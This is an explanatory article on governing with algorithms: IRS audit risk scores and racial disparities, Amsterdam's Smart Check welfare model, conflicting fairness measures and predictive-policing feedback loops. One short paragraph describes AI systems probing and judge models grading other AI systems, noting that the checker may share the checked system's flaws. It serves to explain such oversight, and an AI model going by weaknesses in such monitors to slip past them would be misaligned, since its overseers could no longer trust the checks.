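# Governing with algorithms: AI in audit, policing and investigation, and AI that oversees AI

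## What it means to govern with algorithms

Governance by algorithms is the use of algorithms to set, monitor or enforce rules for people, organisations or other machines. Tax offices use algorithms to choose whom to audit, and police forces use them to compare faces in a crowd with faces on a list. The algorithm may be a model trained on millions of past cases or a short formula that a clerk could work through by hand. Governance of algorithms, by contrast, refers to the rules and institutions that control how people build and use algorithms.

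The French tax authority governs with algorithms when it uses AI to compare the buildings in aerial photographs with what taxpayers have declared. Officials then review the anomalies, according to *AI in Government*, an overview by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, is an example of governing the algorithms themselves. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including a written assessment of each system's purpose, data quality and likely effects, and requires them to stop using AI that doesn't meet those safeguards.

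An AI system that a government uses for oversight can itself be subject to oversight. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began using AI to classify returns and select issues for examination in 2017. Its inspector general later reviewed five high-impact systems that help the agency choose its work and found no documented impact assessment for two of them, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

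### From "code is law" to algorithmic regulation

Katzenbach and Ulbricht (2019), in *Algorithmic governance*, trace the worry that technology rules people as far back as Socrates' concerns about writing, but they name a more direct ancestor in the phrase "code is law", from the US legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Lessig counted software code, or technical architecture more broadly, as one of four forces that regulate behaviour, alongside law, markets and social norms. Code differs from the others in how it enforces rules. A law against copying a film relies on the threat of a penalty afterwards, whereas a player that cannot copy the disc prevents the breach, so nobody has to be caught or punished.

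The US publisher Tim O'Reilly introduced the term "algorithmic regulation" in 2013 and stressed how efficiently automated systems could govern. The critic Evgeny Morozov objected a year later that handing a contested issue to a technical system takes it out of politics. Katzenbach and Ulbricht accept the objection but add that automation can also bring issues into politics, because whoever writes a policy as code has to spell out assumptions that used to stay vague. In Austria and Poland, public disputes over systems that score people's risk of unemployment made such assumptions public.

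A technical check can apply a political standard. For example, two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, a US federal agency, identify job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung defined algorithmic regulation more exactly, as decision-making by systems that continually collect data from the activity they regulate, compute knowledge from those data, and use that knowledge to manage risk or alter behaviour in pursuit of a goal set in advance. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in *Algorithmic regulation*, shorten this to sustained, intentional attempts to use algorithmic decision-making to influence behaviour or manage risk. The word "intentional" excludes social order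 that nobody planned. Katzenbach and Ulbricht prefer the wider word "governance" because it includes such order, but audit and policing are deliberate, so Yeung's concept fits them well.

Her definition has three parts, which she takes from cybernetics, the study of control through feedback. A household thermostat has all three: a set temperature, a thermometer, and a switch that turns on the boiler. Yeung distinguishes two variants of each part, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 forms of algorithmic regulation. Speed enforcement on a road can illustrate them:

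| Part | Variants | On a road |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a standard | Fixed, or adaptive | A limit of 50, or a limit that software changes with the traffic |
| Gathering information | Historic data, or predictions from inferred data | A camera's measurement of a car, or an estimate of which drivers will speed |
| Changing behaviour | Automatic execution, or a recommendation | A fine that goes out with no human involved, or a case in an officer's queue |

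The French property check combines a fixed standard, information about existing structures, and a recommendation to an official. If the check replaced the aerial photograph with an estimate of who will build without declaring it next year, owners would find the result much harder to contest, because nobody can disprove a breach that has not happened yet. OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) makes the related point that, in tax, some risks grow when a system draws inferences from projected future actions as well as from verified past behaviour.

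### Audit, policing and investigation

An audit checks accounts or conduct against a standard. In Austria, for example, the tax administration's Predictive Analytics Competence Centre analyses millions of cases a year. According to the OECD, the centre's models guide both audits of past returns and real-time checks.

Policing means watching for breaches and intervening. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) describes extensive use of face recognition and other biometric technology by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

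An investigation establishes what happened in one case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS has contracted for AI tools to help build criminal cases.

The same error rate matters differently in audit, policing and investigation. A tax office can run software over every return without time pressure, and a taxpayer wrongly selected for audit usually loses time and money on correspondence before anyone reaches a finding. A police officer may have only seconds to decide whether to act on a match, and if the match is false, the stop has already happened by the time anyone reviews it. In an investigation, a tool's average accuracy over thousands of cases is weak evidence that its output is right in the case at hand.

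### The chain from data to appeal

Automated oversight is any check on conduct, accounts or systems in which software does part of the finding or judging. Most of it follows the same steps: software scores or matches data and flags cases, a person checks the flags, and a decision is made that can be appealed.

Governing with algorithms starts with data, and errors in the data can affect every later step. The five IRS systems the inspector general reviewed all draw on one data warehouse. According to ExecutiveGov, the warehouse's own internal web page advises users not to rely on its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions. IRS staff told the inspector general that they had checked the data and judged them fit for use, but four of the five systems had no documentation of such testing. The staff may well have done the checks, but an outsider cannot confirm that they did.

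Software then uses the data to score cases or match records. A *risk score* is a model's numerical estimate of how likely a case is to involve a breach. Matching links two records, such as a building in a photograph and a line in a tax declaration, or finds that one has no counterpart.

A *flag* is a case the system picks out for review. Being flagged does not establish guilt. If the system produces scores, someone has to decide how high a score must be for a case to be flagged. That choice often depends as much on staffing as on statistics, because an office with enough staff to open 500 audits has little use for 5,000 flags.

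In the human check that follows, an official examines the flagged case and keeps or drops it. The next step is a decision, such as a tax bill, an arrest or a stopped payment. The person affected can appeal, but an appeal is of little use unless they can find out why the system picked their case. Appeals also correct only wrongful flags, not missed cases, because a fraudster whom the software misses has no reason to complain.

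The *base rate* is the share of all cases that involve a breach. A *false positive* is a case that the system flags although there is no breach. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that involve a breach. When the base rate is low, precision can be poor even for a model that is right about most cases.

The OMB memorandum's safeguards also depend on where in the chain the software sits. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. Under the previous administration, the test was whether the output would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the think tank Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 federal inventories. Of the uses that had carried the old risk label, 175 kept an equivalent one and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32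 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the downgraded group included systems that sort threats at FBI field offices and support investigations. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be far easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover some trivial tools, but it still looks better for oversight, because a flag determines which cases an official sees, even when no official would call it the basis for a decision.

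### How much of this governments do

Researchers at Stanford and New York University surveyed the US federal government's use of AI in the 2020 report *Government by Algorithm*. That December, an executive order first required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into statute two years later. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, about five times the number for 2023.

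The 256 uses that Brookings counts as supporting law enforcement at the Department of Justice and DHS make up about 7% of the federal AI inventory. Justice has 170 of them, which is 54% of its list, and DHS has 86, which is 36% of its list. The 7% figure leaves out tax compliance, which the IRS handles. GAO found that the IRS's list of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, and the inspector general put it at 225 that December.

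The growth rates should be treated with more caution than the totals. Government Executive reports a one-year rise of 105%, and Brookings reports 69%. They agree on the total for 2025, but Government Executive starts from 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings's percentage implies a starting total of roughly 2,130. Some of the rise also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed how it reported its use of AI but had made no major change to the use itself.

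The inventory also includes systems that are not in operation, such as pilots, projects still in development and retired systems. Retired systems make up about 9% of the total. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and other agencies may withhold national security uses. The IRS could keep 65 of its 126 uses off the public list as sensitive or as research. GAO also found that the IRS's internal inventory was missing the AI tools for building criminal cases, which it should have included. The reporting rules have changed as well. In 2023, federal guidance told agencies to list every regression model, however simple, a category that includes many risk scores. The 2024 guidance dropped that instruction.

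Published counts can quickly become outdated. The FBI listed 50 AI uses in January 2026, but later that year its chief AI officer told a conference that it had 139 approved uses (FedScoop, *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed*, 2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, accused DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the minimal transparency standards the Trump administration set. The count of 256 is therefore rough, with errors in both directions. The omissions probably matter more for enforcement, where agencies have the most reason for secrecy.

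The clearest cross-country data on governments' use of AI comes from tax. The share of tax administrations that reported using AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, when another 24% were introducing it, according to OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which 79% of the member countries that use AI in tax apply it to enforcement and compliance.

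The evidence is patchier outside tax. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* examined 200 government uses and found oversight less common than public services or internal operations, though about a third of the uses could help with accountability or with spotting anomalies. The OECD warns against generalising from its sample. Enforcement is the largest category in a separate database of about 700 systems in Latin America and the Caribbean, but that category also includes registration and notarising data. Officials also suggested to the OECD that older systems go unreported because people no longer think of them as AI. If so, surveys will tend to miss the models that tax offices have relied on longest.

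AI developers now also use algorithms to enforce rules on other machines. To test a *language model*, an AI system that reads and writes text, such as the model behind a chatbot, they can have another AI system probe it for unwanted behaviour. A *judge model*, an AI system that grades another system's behaviour or output against written criteria, can then assess the results. The chain is much the same, with transcripts in place of tax returns, but the checker may now be built like the system it checks and prone to the same mistakes.

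## Risk scores that choose whom to audit

The IRS audited about 0.5% of the individual tax returns filed for 2014. An agency that can check so few files needs a way to choose them, such as a risk score. Which files a score selects depends largely on decisions people make before any statistical work begins, above all on what the model is meant to detect.

### From old files to a list of names

To build a risk score, an agency starts with past cases whose outcome it knows. Each file pairs what the agency knew beforehand, such as reported income or the number of children claimed, with what an auditor later found. How the agency chose those cases matters a great deal. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two sources at the IRS. For its research audits, the agency draws a random sample of about 14,000 returns a year and checks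 each one almost line by line. For its operational audits, some 780,000 for 2014, it mostly picks returns that already look suspicious.

The operational files are plentiful, but they leave out everyone the agency had no reason to suspect. A model trained only on them can learn the agency's old pattern of suspicion along with the real signs of error, and can thus contribute to the feedback loops better known from predictive policing.

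Next, someone has to choose which measure of non-compliance the model predicts. It could be the chance that an audit finds any error, the total tax the audit would recover, or the amount of one particular benefit that the taxpayer wrongly claimed. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS has historically used a classifier, a model that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported but not by how much.

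Training means adjusting the model until its predictions fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. Elzayn and colleagues, who built their own models to study the IRS's choices, used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of simple questions about a return. The researchers split the data into five parts, trained a model on four and used it to predict the fifth, and repeated this until every return had a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. A model tested on its own training data can look accurate only because it has memorised the answers.

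The finished model scores every new case. The agency can then audit the cases above a fixed threshold, or work down a ranked list until its auditors run out of time. The choice makes little difference, because an office that can audit 1.45% of claimants in effect sets its threshold at the score of the last claimant it reaches.

### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Suppose an agency receives N claims. A share b of them is wrongful, which is the base rate. The model flags a share d of the wrongful claims (the detection rate) and a share f of the sound ones (the false-positive rate). That produces N × b × d correct flags and N × (1 − b) × f false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

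precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are wrongful, and its model flags 70% of the wrongful claims and 5% of the sound ones. The model flags 14,000 of the 20,000 wrongful claims and misses 6,000. It also flags 49,000 of the 980,000 sound claims. Of the 63,000 flagged claims, 14,000 are wrongful, a precision of 22%.

If the agency picked 63,000 claims at random, it would find about 1,260 wrongful ones. With the score, it finds eleven times as many, but 78% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Agencies tend to quote the first result and their critics the second.

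The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that a claim is wrongful are 2 to 98. A flag multiplies those odds by d / f, here 70 / 5 = 14, which gives 28 to 98, or 2 to 7. The model determines the multiplier but not the starting odds, which depend on the population. With a base rate of 20%, the same model would have a precision of 78%, so its precision in one programme is no guide to how it would do in another.

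Overall accuracy is a poor guide too. The model in the example classifies 94.5% of all claims correctly, but a model that flagged no claims would classify 98% correctly.

Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false flags. The middle row of this table is the example above, and the other rows use invented but plausible rates:

| Threshold | Wrongful claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | All flags | Precision |
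|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17,000 (85%) | 147,000 (15%) | 164,000 | 10% |
| Middle | 14,000 (70%) | 49,000 (5%) | 63,000 | 22% |
| High | 8,000 (40%) | 9,800 (1%) | 17,800 | 45% |

The yield falls quickly as the threshold is lowered, which the averages don't show. Going from the middle threshold to the low one adds 101,000 flags but finds only 3,000 more wrongful claims, and that 3% yield is hardly better than picking at random. The right threshold depends on how much a fruitless check burdens the agency and the person checked, which a model can't determine, so a threshold that is reasonable for sending a letter may be indefensible for a home visit.

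### Whom the IRS audits

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits, but Elzayn and colleagues found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. They used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and got similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018.

The researchers had to estimate taxpayers' race from their names and addresses. They started with the share of Black people in the population and adjusted it by how common a taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood were among Black people compared with others. The neighbourhoods were census block groups, which typically contain 600 to 3,000 people. The method assumes that the three clues are independent of each other among people of the same race. The researchers concede this is probably false, so they compared the results with about 2.5 million matched voter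 records from North Carolina, where voters had reported their own race, and found the estimates reasonably accurate.

The researchers had only an estimated probability that each taxpayer was Black, so they calculated audit rates by race in two ways. The first method split each return, so that someone with a 70% probability of being Black counted as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. It understates the true gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other people with the same estimated probability. The second method fitted a straight line through audit rates as the probability rises from zero to one, which gave a gap of 1.34 points. It overstates the true gap if people with distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods face more audits for some other reason,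 such as low income. The North Carolina records showed both patterns, so the true gap should lie between the two figures, which is why the headline result is a range.

Most of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends heavily on how many children they have. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants of any race more than four times as often as other taxpayers. Together, these two facts explain only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' main breakdown. Among claimants, the IRS audited roughly 3.0% of Black taxpayers and 1.0% of others. An automated programme selects about three-quarters of claimants' audits before an examiner looks at the return, so individual prejudice in choosing whom to audit is an unlikely cause.

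Perhaps, then, Black claimants simply underreport more tax. On average they do, but within every band of underreporting the IRS still audited them more. The researchers went further and used the random research audits, where the true answer is known, to simulate different targets. In each simulation they ranked claimants by a target and "audited" the top 1.45%, the share that the IRS really audits. An "actual" row below assumes perfect knowledge of each return, and a "predicted" row uses a trained model:

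| How the claimants are ranked | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's real selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| All underreported tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

So the gap reverses when the target changes from wrongly claimed credits to all underreported tax, because the two targets find different kinds of error. Wrongly claimed credits mostly involve children who do not meet the rules, for instance because they lived with the taxpayer for half the year or less. This error is more common on Black claimants' returns than on others (27% against 16%). The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates contribute, because an unmarried partner who helps to support a child often can't claim for that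 child. The largest sums of underreported tax belong to a small, disproportionately non-Black group who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit. There is also no limit on how much income someone can hide, whereas a wrongly claimed credit can't exceed the maximum credit, which for the EITC was about $6,100 in 2014.

The researchers trained models to predict whether an audit would find at least $100 instead of how much it would find. This raised the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the models targeted total underreporting, but lowered it when they targeted wrongly claimed credits. The IRS was mainly looking for wrongly claimed credits, so predicting the chance of an error instead of its size does not seem to explain the real gap, which depended on which errors counted as relevant.

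The IRS keeps its selection model confidential, and the researchers could not publish the details they saw, so the claim that the target caused the gap rests on simulation. The simulation is still good evidence, because public documents describe the main programme's purpose as finding ineligible credit claims, and simulating that target produces nearly the same gap as in the real audits.

It explains only part of the gap. A perfect ranking by wrongly claimed credits would produce a gap of 1.1 points, but the actual gap is 2.0, and the researchers trace part of the excess to prediction errors. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimed child is the taxpayer's. Those records omit the father for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns and 37% of children on others' returns, so a Black father's valid claim is harder to verify. When the researchers removed six features that were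 strongly correlated with race from their own credit model, it performed about as well and the gap shrank considerably. The IRS might not be able to remove the same features, but the result suggests that some of the disparity is not needed for accuracy.

One reason an agency might prefer the target that recovers less money is that the audits cost less. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, while any other EITC audit costs about $23 because the agency does nearly all of them by mail. Switching to total underreporting at the same number of audits would raise costs almost tenfold, although the extra tax found would far exceed the extra spending. In the short run, the IRS would probably have to audit fewer people because it has a limited number of examiners who can work through a business's accounts.

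Other evidence suggests that the cheap audits are worse value than they seem. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, against $5 for people below the median. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that face-to-face audits generally improve people's later reporting, while postal audits sometimes make it worse. A score that maximises what this year's audits find would not account for these later changes in reporting.

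### Amsterdam's Smart Check

While the IRS study looked for bias in a system already in use, Amsterdam tried to remove bias before putting its system into use. In 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came to light, the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. It later gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the system with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. This account draws mainly on Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and on the joint article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

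In Amsterdam a caseworker reads each application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city intended Smart Check to take over this first screening, reduce the number of investigations and raise the share that were justified. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 fewer people would face debt collection.

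The model used 15 features, among them an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that is easier to understand than most, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56. One employee would then check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms.

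The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

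To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had merited investigation and more weight to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. This made errors less common among non-Western applicants in the training data than in the original files. After this change, Western and non-Western applicants had nearly the same share of wrongful flags in testing, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests.

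In the 2023 live pilot, on nearly 1,600 applications, both gains disappeared. The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and these were barely more likely to uncover a problem than those caseworkers started.

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training files were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If we read the score as a probability and take 7% as a rough base rate, then by the earlier odds calculation, a score of 0.56 from an evenly split training set corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of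 it may be chance, since 1,600 applications yield few wrongful flags to compare between groups, but a correction fitted to old files may also fail to work on new applicants.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have struggled to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

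The Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients, had already persuaded officials to drop some variables, and in March 2022 it called for an end to the whole experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. That rate partly supports the council's point, because at 3% even the fairly good model in the million-claims example would be wrong about 70% of the people it flagged. But Smart Check looked for any significant error, which is more common than fraud, and the caseworkers also screened everyone.

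### Why a score cannot be fair by every measure

Amsterdam had to decide what an unbiased model would be. Lighthouse Reports calculated several common measures for the original version, before the reweighting:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that it flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
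| False positive rate | Share of people with sound applications that it flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who have sound applications | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Among people with sound applications, the model was much more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Someone could therefore use a correct figure to show that the model discriminated against either group.

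This happens because the groups have different base rates. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled "investigation worthy". Suppose 2% of claims in group A and 4% in group B are wrongful, and a model detects 70% of wrongful claims and flags 5% of sound ones in each group. The precision formula then gives 22% for group A and 37% for group B, so a flag is weaker evidence against a member of A. The model also flags 6.3% of group A and 7.6% of group B.

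The agency could adjust the model so that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. To lower precision in group B to 22% with the detection rate unchanged, it would have to flag 10% of B's sound claims, making innocent people in B twice as likely to be flagged as those in A. When base rates differ, no imperfect model that catches anything can have the same precision, detection rate and false-positive rate in both groups. Better data reduce the number of errors, but the conflict remains until there are none.

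The algebra rules out equality on every measure of bias at once, but a model with avoidable errors can improve on several together. The IRS researchers' experiment with the six features suggests that such errors exist. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it writes that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another. Amsterdam did face that trade-off, because its reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongful flags by nationality but widened the gap in false discovery rates. The reweighting also made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

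The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it saw needless investigation as the main harm and thought every group should carry the same burden of it. This choice is defensible for welfare applicants, but a court or an official deciding how seriously to take a particular flag would have reason to care more about the false discovery rate.

Base rates also depend partly on who judges the cases and which breach is counted. Amsterdam's came from the judgements of past investigators, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. In the IRS study, Black claimants had a higher error rate than other claimants for ineligible children, but a lower one for large amounts of hidden business income. An agency that cites base rates to defend a gap between groups still has to explain why it chose to look for that breach.

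### The agencies' case for scoring

The argument for risk scores is that they spare innocent people from investigation. In the million-claims example, an agency that audited at random would have to open 700,000 files to find the 14,000 wrongful claims that the score finds, and would investigate 686,000 people who had done nothing wrong. With the score, it investigates 49,000 such people. Amsterdam made this argument in the Algorithm Register, writing that better estimates would mean fewer unnecessary investigations. Until 2007, the city had visited the home of every applicant.

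Scores can do even better where errors are common and there are few auditors. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, about 90% of the EITC returns that either prediction model put in the top 1.45% contained some underreporting. That figure includes honest mistakes, and roughly a quarter of the programme's payments are improper.

Selecting people by tip-off has few advantages over using a risk score. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked for the office had secretly recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court. A score at least applies the same criteria to everybody, and outsiders can test it in a way they can't test a neighbour's motives.

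However, outperforming random selection is easy. The relevant comparison for Amsterdam was with its own caseworkers, and the pilot showed no clear gain over them. The Register entry still contains the claim that the model assesses applications better than staff do, although it also lists the system as out of use. Random audits also show an agency what its model has been missing, which scores can't do, and nobody could have simulated the alternatives to the IRS's target without them.

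When a city stops using a risk score, decisions return to people who have biases of their own. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a decision to go back". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. One reasonable answer is that a model applies the same mistake to every applicant in the city, while caseworkers' mistakes partly cancel out. That argument supports testing caseworkers as well, but Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias.

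Some critics reject scoring however well it performs. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) collects cases from nine countries and argues that risk profiling hides structural discrimination behind an appearance of objectivity, which weakens accountability. Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, is less sure. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site, she says that whether governments should stop scoring people is a difficult question, but that optimising a model afterwards does not address the causes of discrimination.

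Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, proposed that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The same arithmetic would determine its precision, but a person flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter about benefits instead of a visit from an investigator.

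## Predictive policing and learning from past searches

A risk score is based on the cases officials chose to examine, and it then helps them choose the next ones. This can create a *feedback loop*, in which a system guides where people look and what they find becomes the data it later learns from. The best-known examples come from predictive policing, the use of past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it.

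Police learn of a crime only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, and officers come across more crime in the streets they patrol most. In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a post for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, the statistician Kristian Lum argues that a model trained on police records therefore learns patterns of recorded crime, which may differ a good deal from patterns of actual crime. Audit files have the same weakness, because what they record depends on where auditors looked.

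Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A label is the known outcome of a case, such as "underreported" or "correct" for a tax return, so a return that nobody audits has no label. The core of the problem, according to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), is that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long known a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises because doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to some patients.

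Missing labels affect both training and testing. A model has to extrapolate to the kinds of cases that officials left alone, and nobody can check whether it does so correctly. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) adds that this applies to people as much as to machines, so an agency can't show that its officials were right to leave those cases alone either. In policing, missing labels can also be harder to notice, because a street without patrols can look like one without crime, whereas an unaudited return is visibly missing from the audit results.

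### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts, Eastside and Westside, have the same amount of crime. Past patrols favoured Eastside, so the record shows 60 incidents there and 40 in Westside. In each round, the police send their patrol to the district with the higher count, where it records 5 new incidents. The patrol would record 5 in Westside too, but it never goes there.

| Rounds | Eastside | Westside | Eastside's share of the record |
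|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 85 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| 100 | 560 | 40 | 93% |

After ten rounds the record shows 110 incidents in one district and 40 in the other, although crime is still evenly split. The new data would not alert the police to the mistake, because every newly recorded incident came from the district that the record pointed to. The method's predictions would therefore appear correct every time they were tested against the record.

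Dividing patrols in proportion to the record would stop the error from growing but would not correct it. Patrols would find 3 incidents a round in Eastside and 2 in Westside, so after ten rounds the record would contain 90 incidents in Eastside and 60 in Westside, and Eastside's share would still be 60%. If the police split their time equally, the totals would be 85 and 65, and further rounds would bring the shares closer to half and half.

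### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) adds chance to this picture with an imagined urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for a district and each ball for a recorded incident. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

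When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. An urn that starts with 60 red and 40 black usually settles somewhere between 50% and 70% red. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. The police would end up with a stable estimate that reflects the old record and luck.

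When the crime rates differ, one district eventually takes all the patrols. Let x be district A's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances that a visit to A or B finds a crime. A's share of the *new* balls is then

x × a / (x × a + (1 − x) × b)

If a and b differ, this equals x only when x is 0 or 1, so no mixture is stable. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn ends up entirely B's colour, although B has only 52% of the crime. B gains because police find slightly more crime per visit there, and each find brings more visits.

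This result describes the very long run, however. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and the officer makes one visit a day, A's share would on average still be about 38% after 400 years. The shift is faster when the neighbourhoods differ more or when old balls are removed sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug incidents, giving each old ball a 1% chance of being removed per round. The busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

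Residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Reports can remove much of the loop, though Ensign and colleagues stress that they cannot remove it entirely. If residents' reports and crimes found by patrols count equally and both reflect true crime rates, the paper's formula gives the higher-crime Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. Runaway feedback is therefore a much greater danger for drug possession, which has no victim to call the police, than for burglary.

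The researchers' correction discounts incidents that police found on patrols the system directed. Suppose patrols go to district A on 90 days out of 100 and to B on the other 10, and find one crime on each visit. The raw record would show 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The correction randomly drops 90% of the incidents in A and 10% of those in B, which leaves 9 in each. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. In simulations with the correction, the urn model recovered the true ratio of crime between districts. A commercial forecasting algorithm did too, though its results were noisier.

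The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and that residents report it at its true rate. The researchers concede that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that without these assumptions their solution might fail. The correction also can't work in the example of Eastside and Westside, because there are no visits to Westside to reweight.

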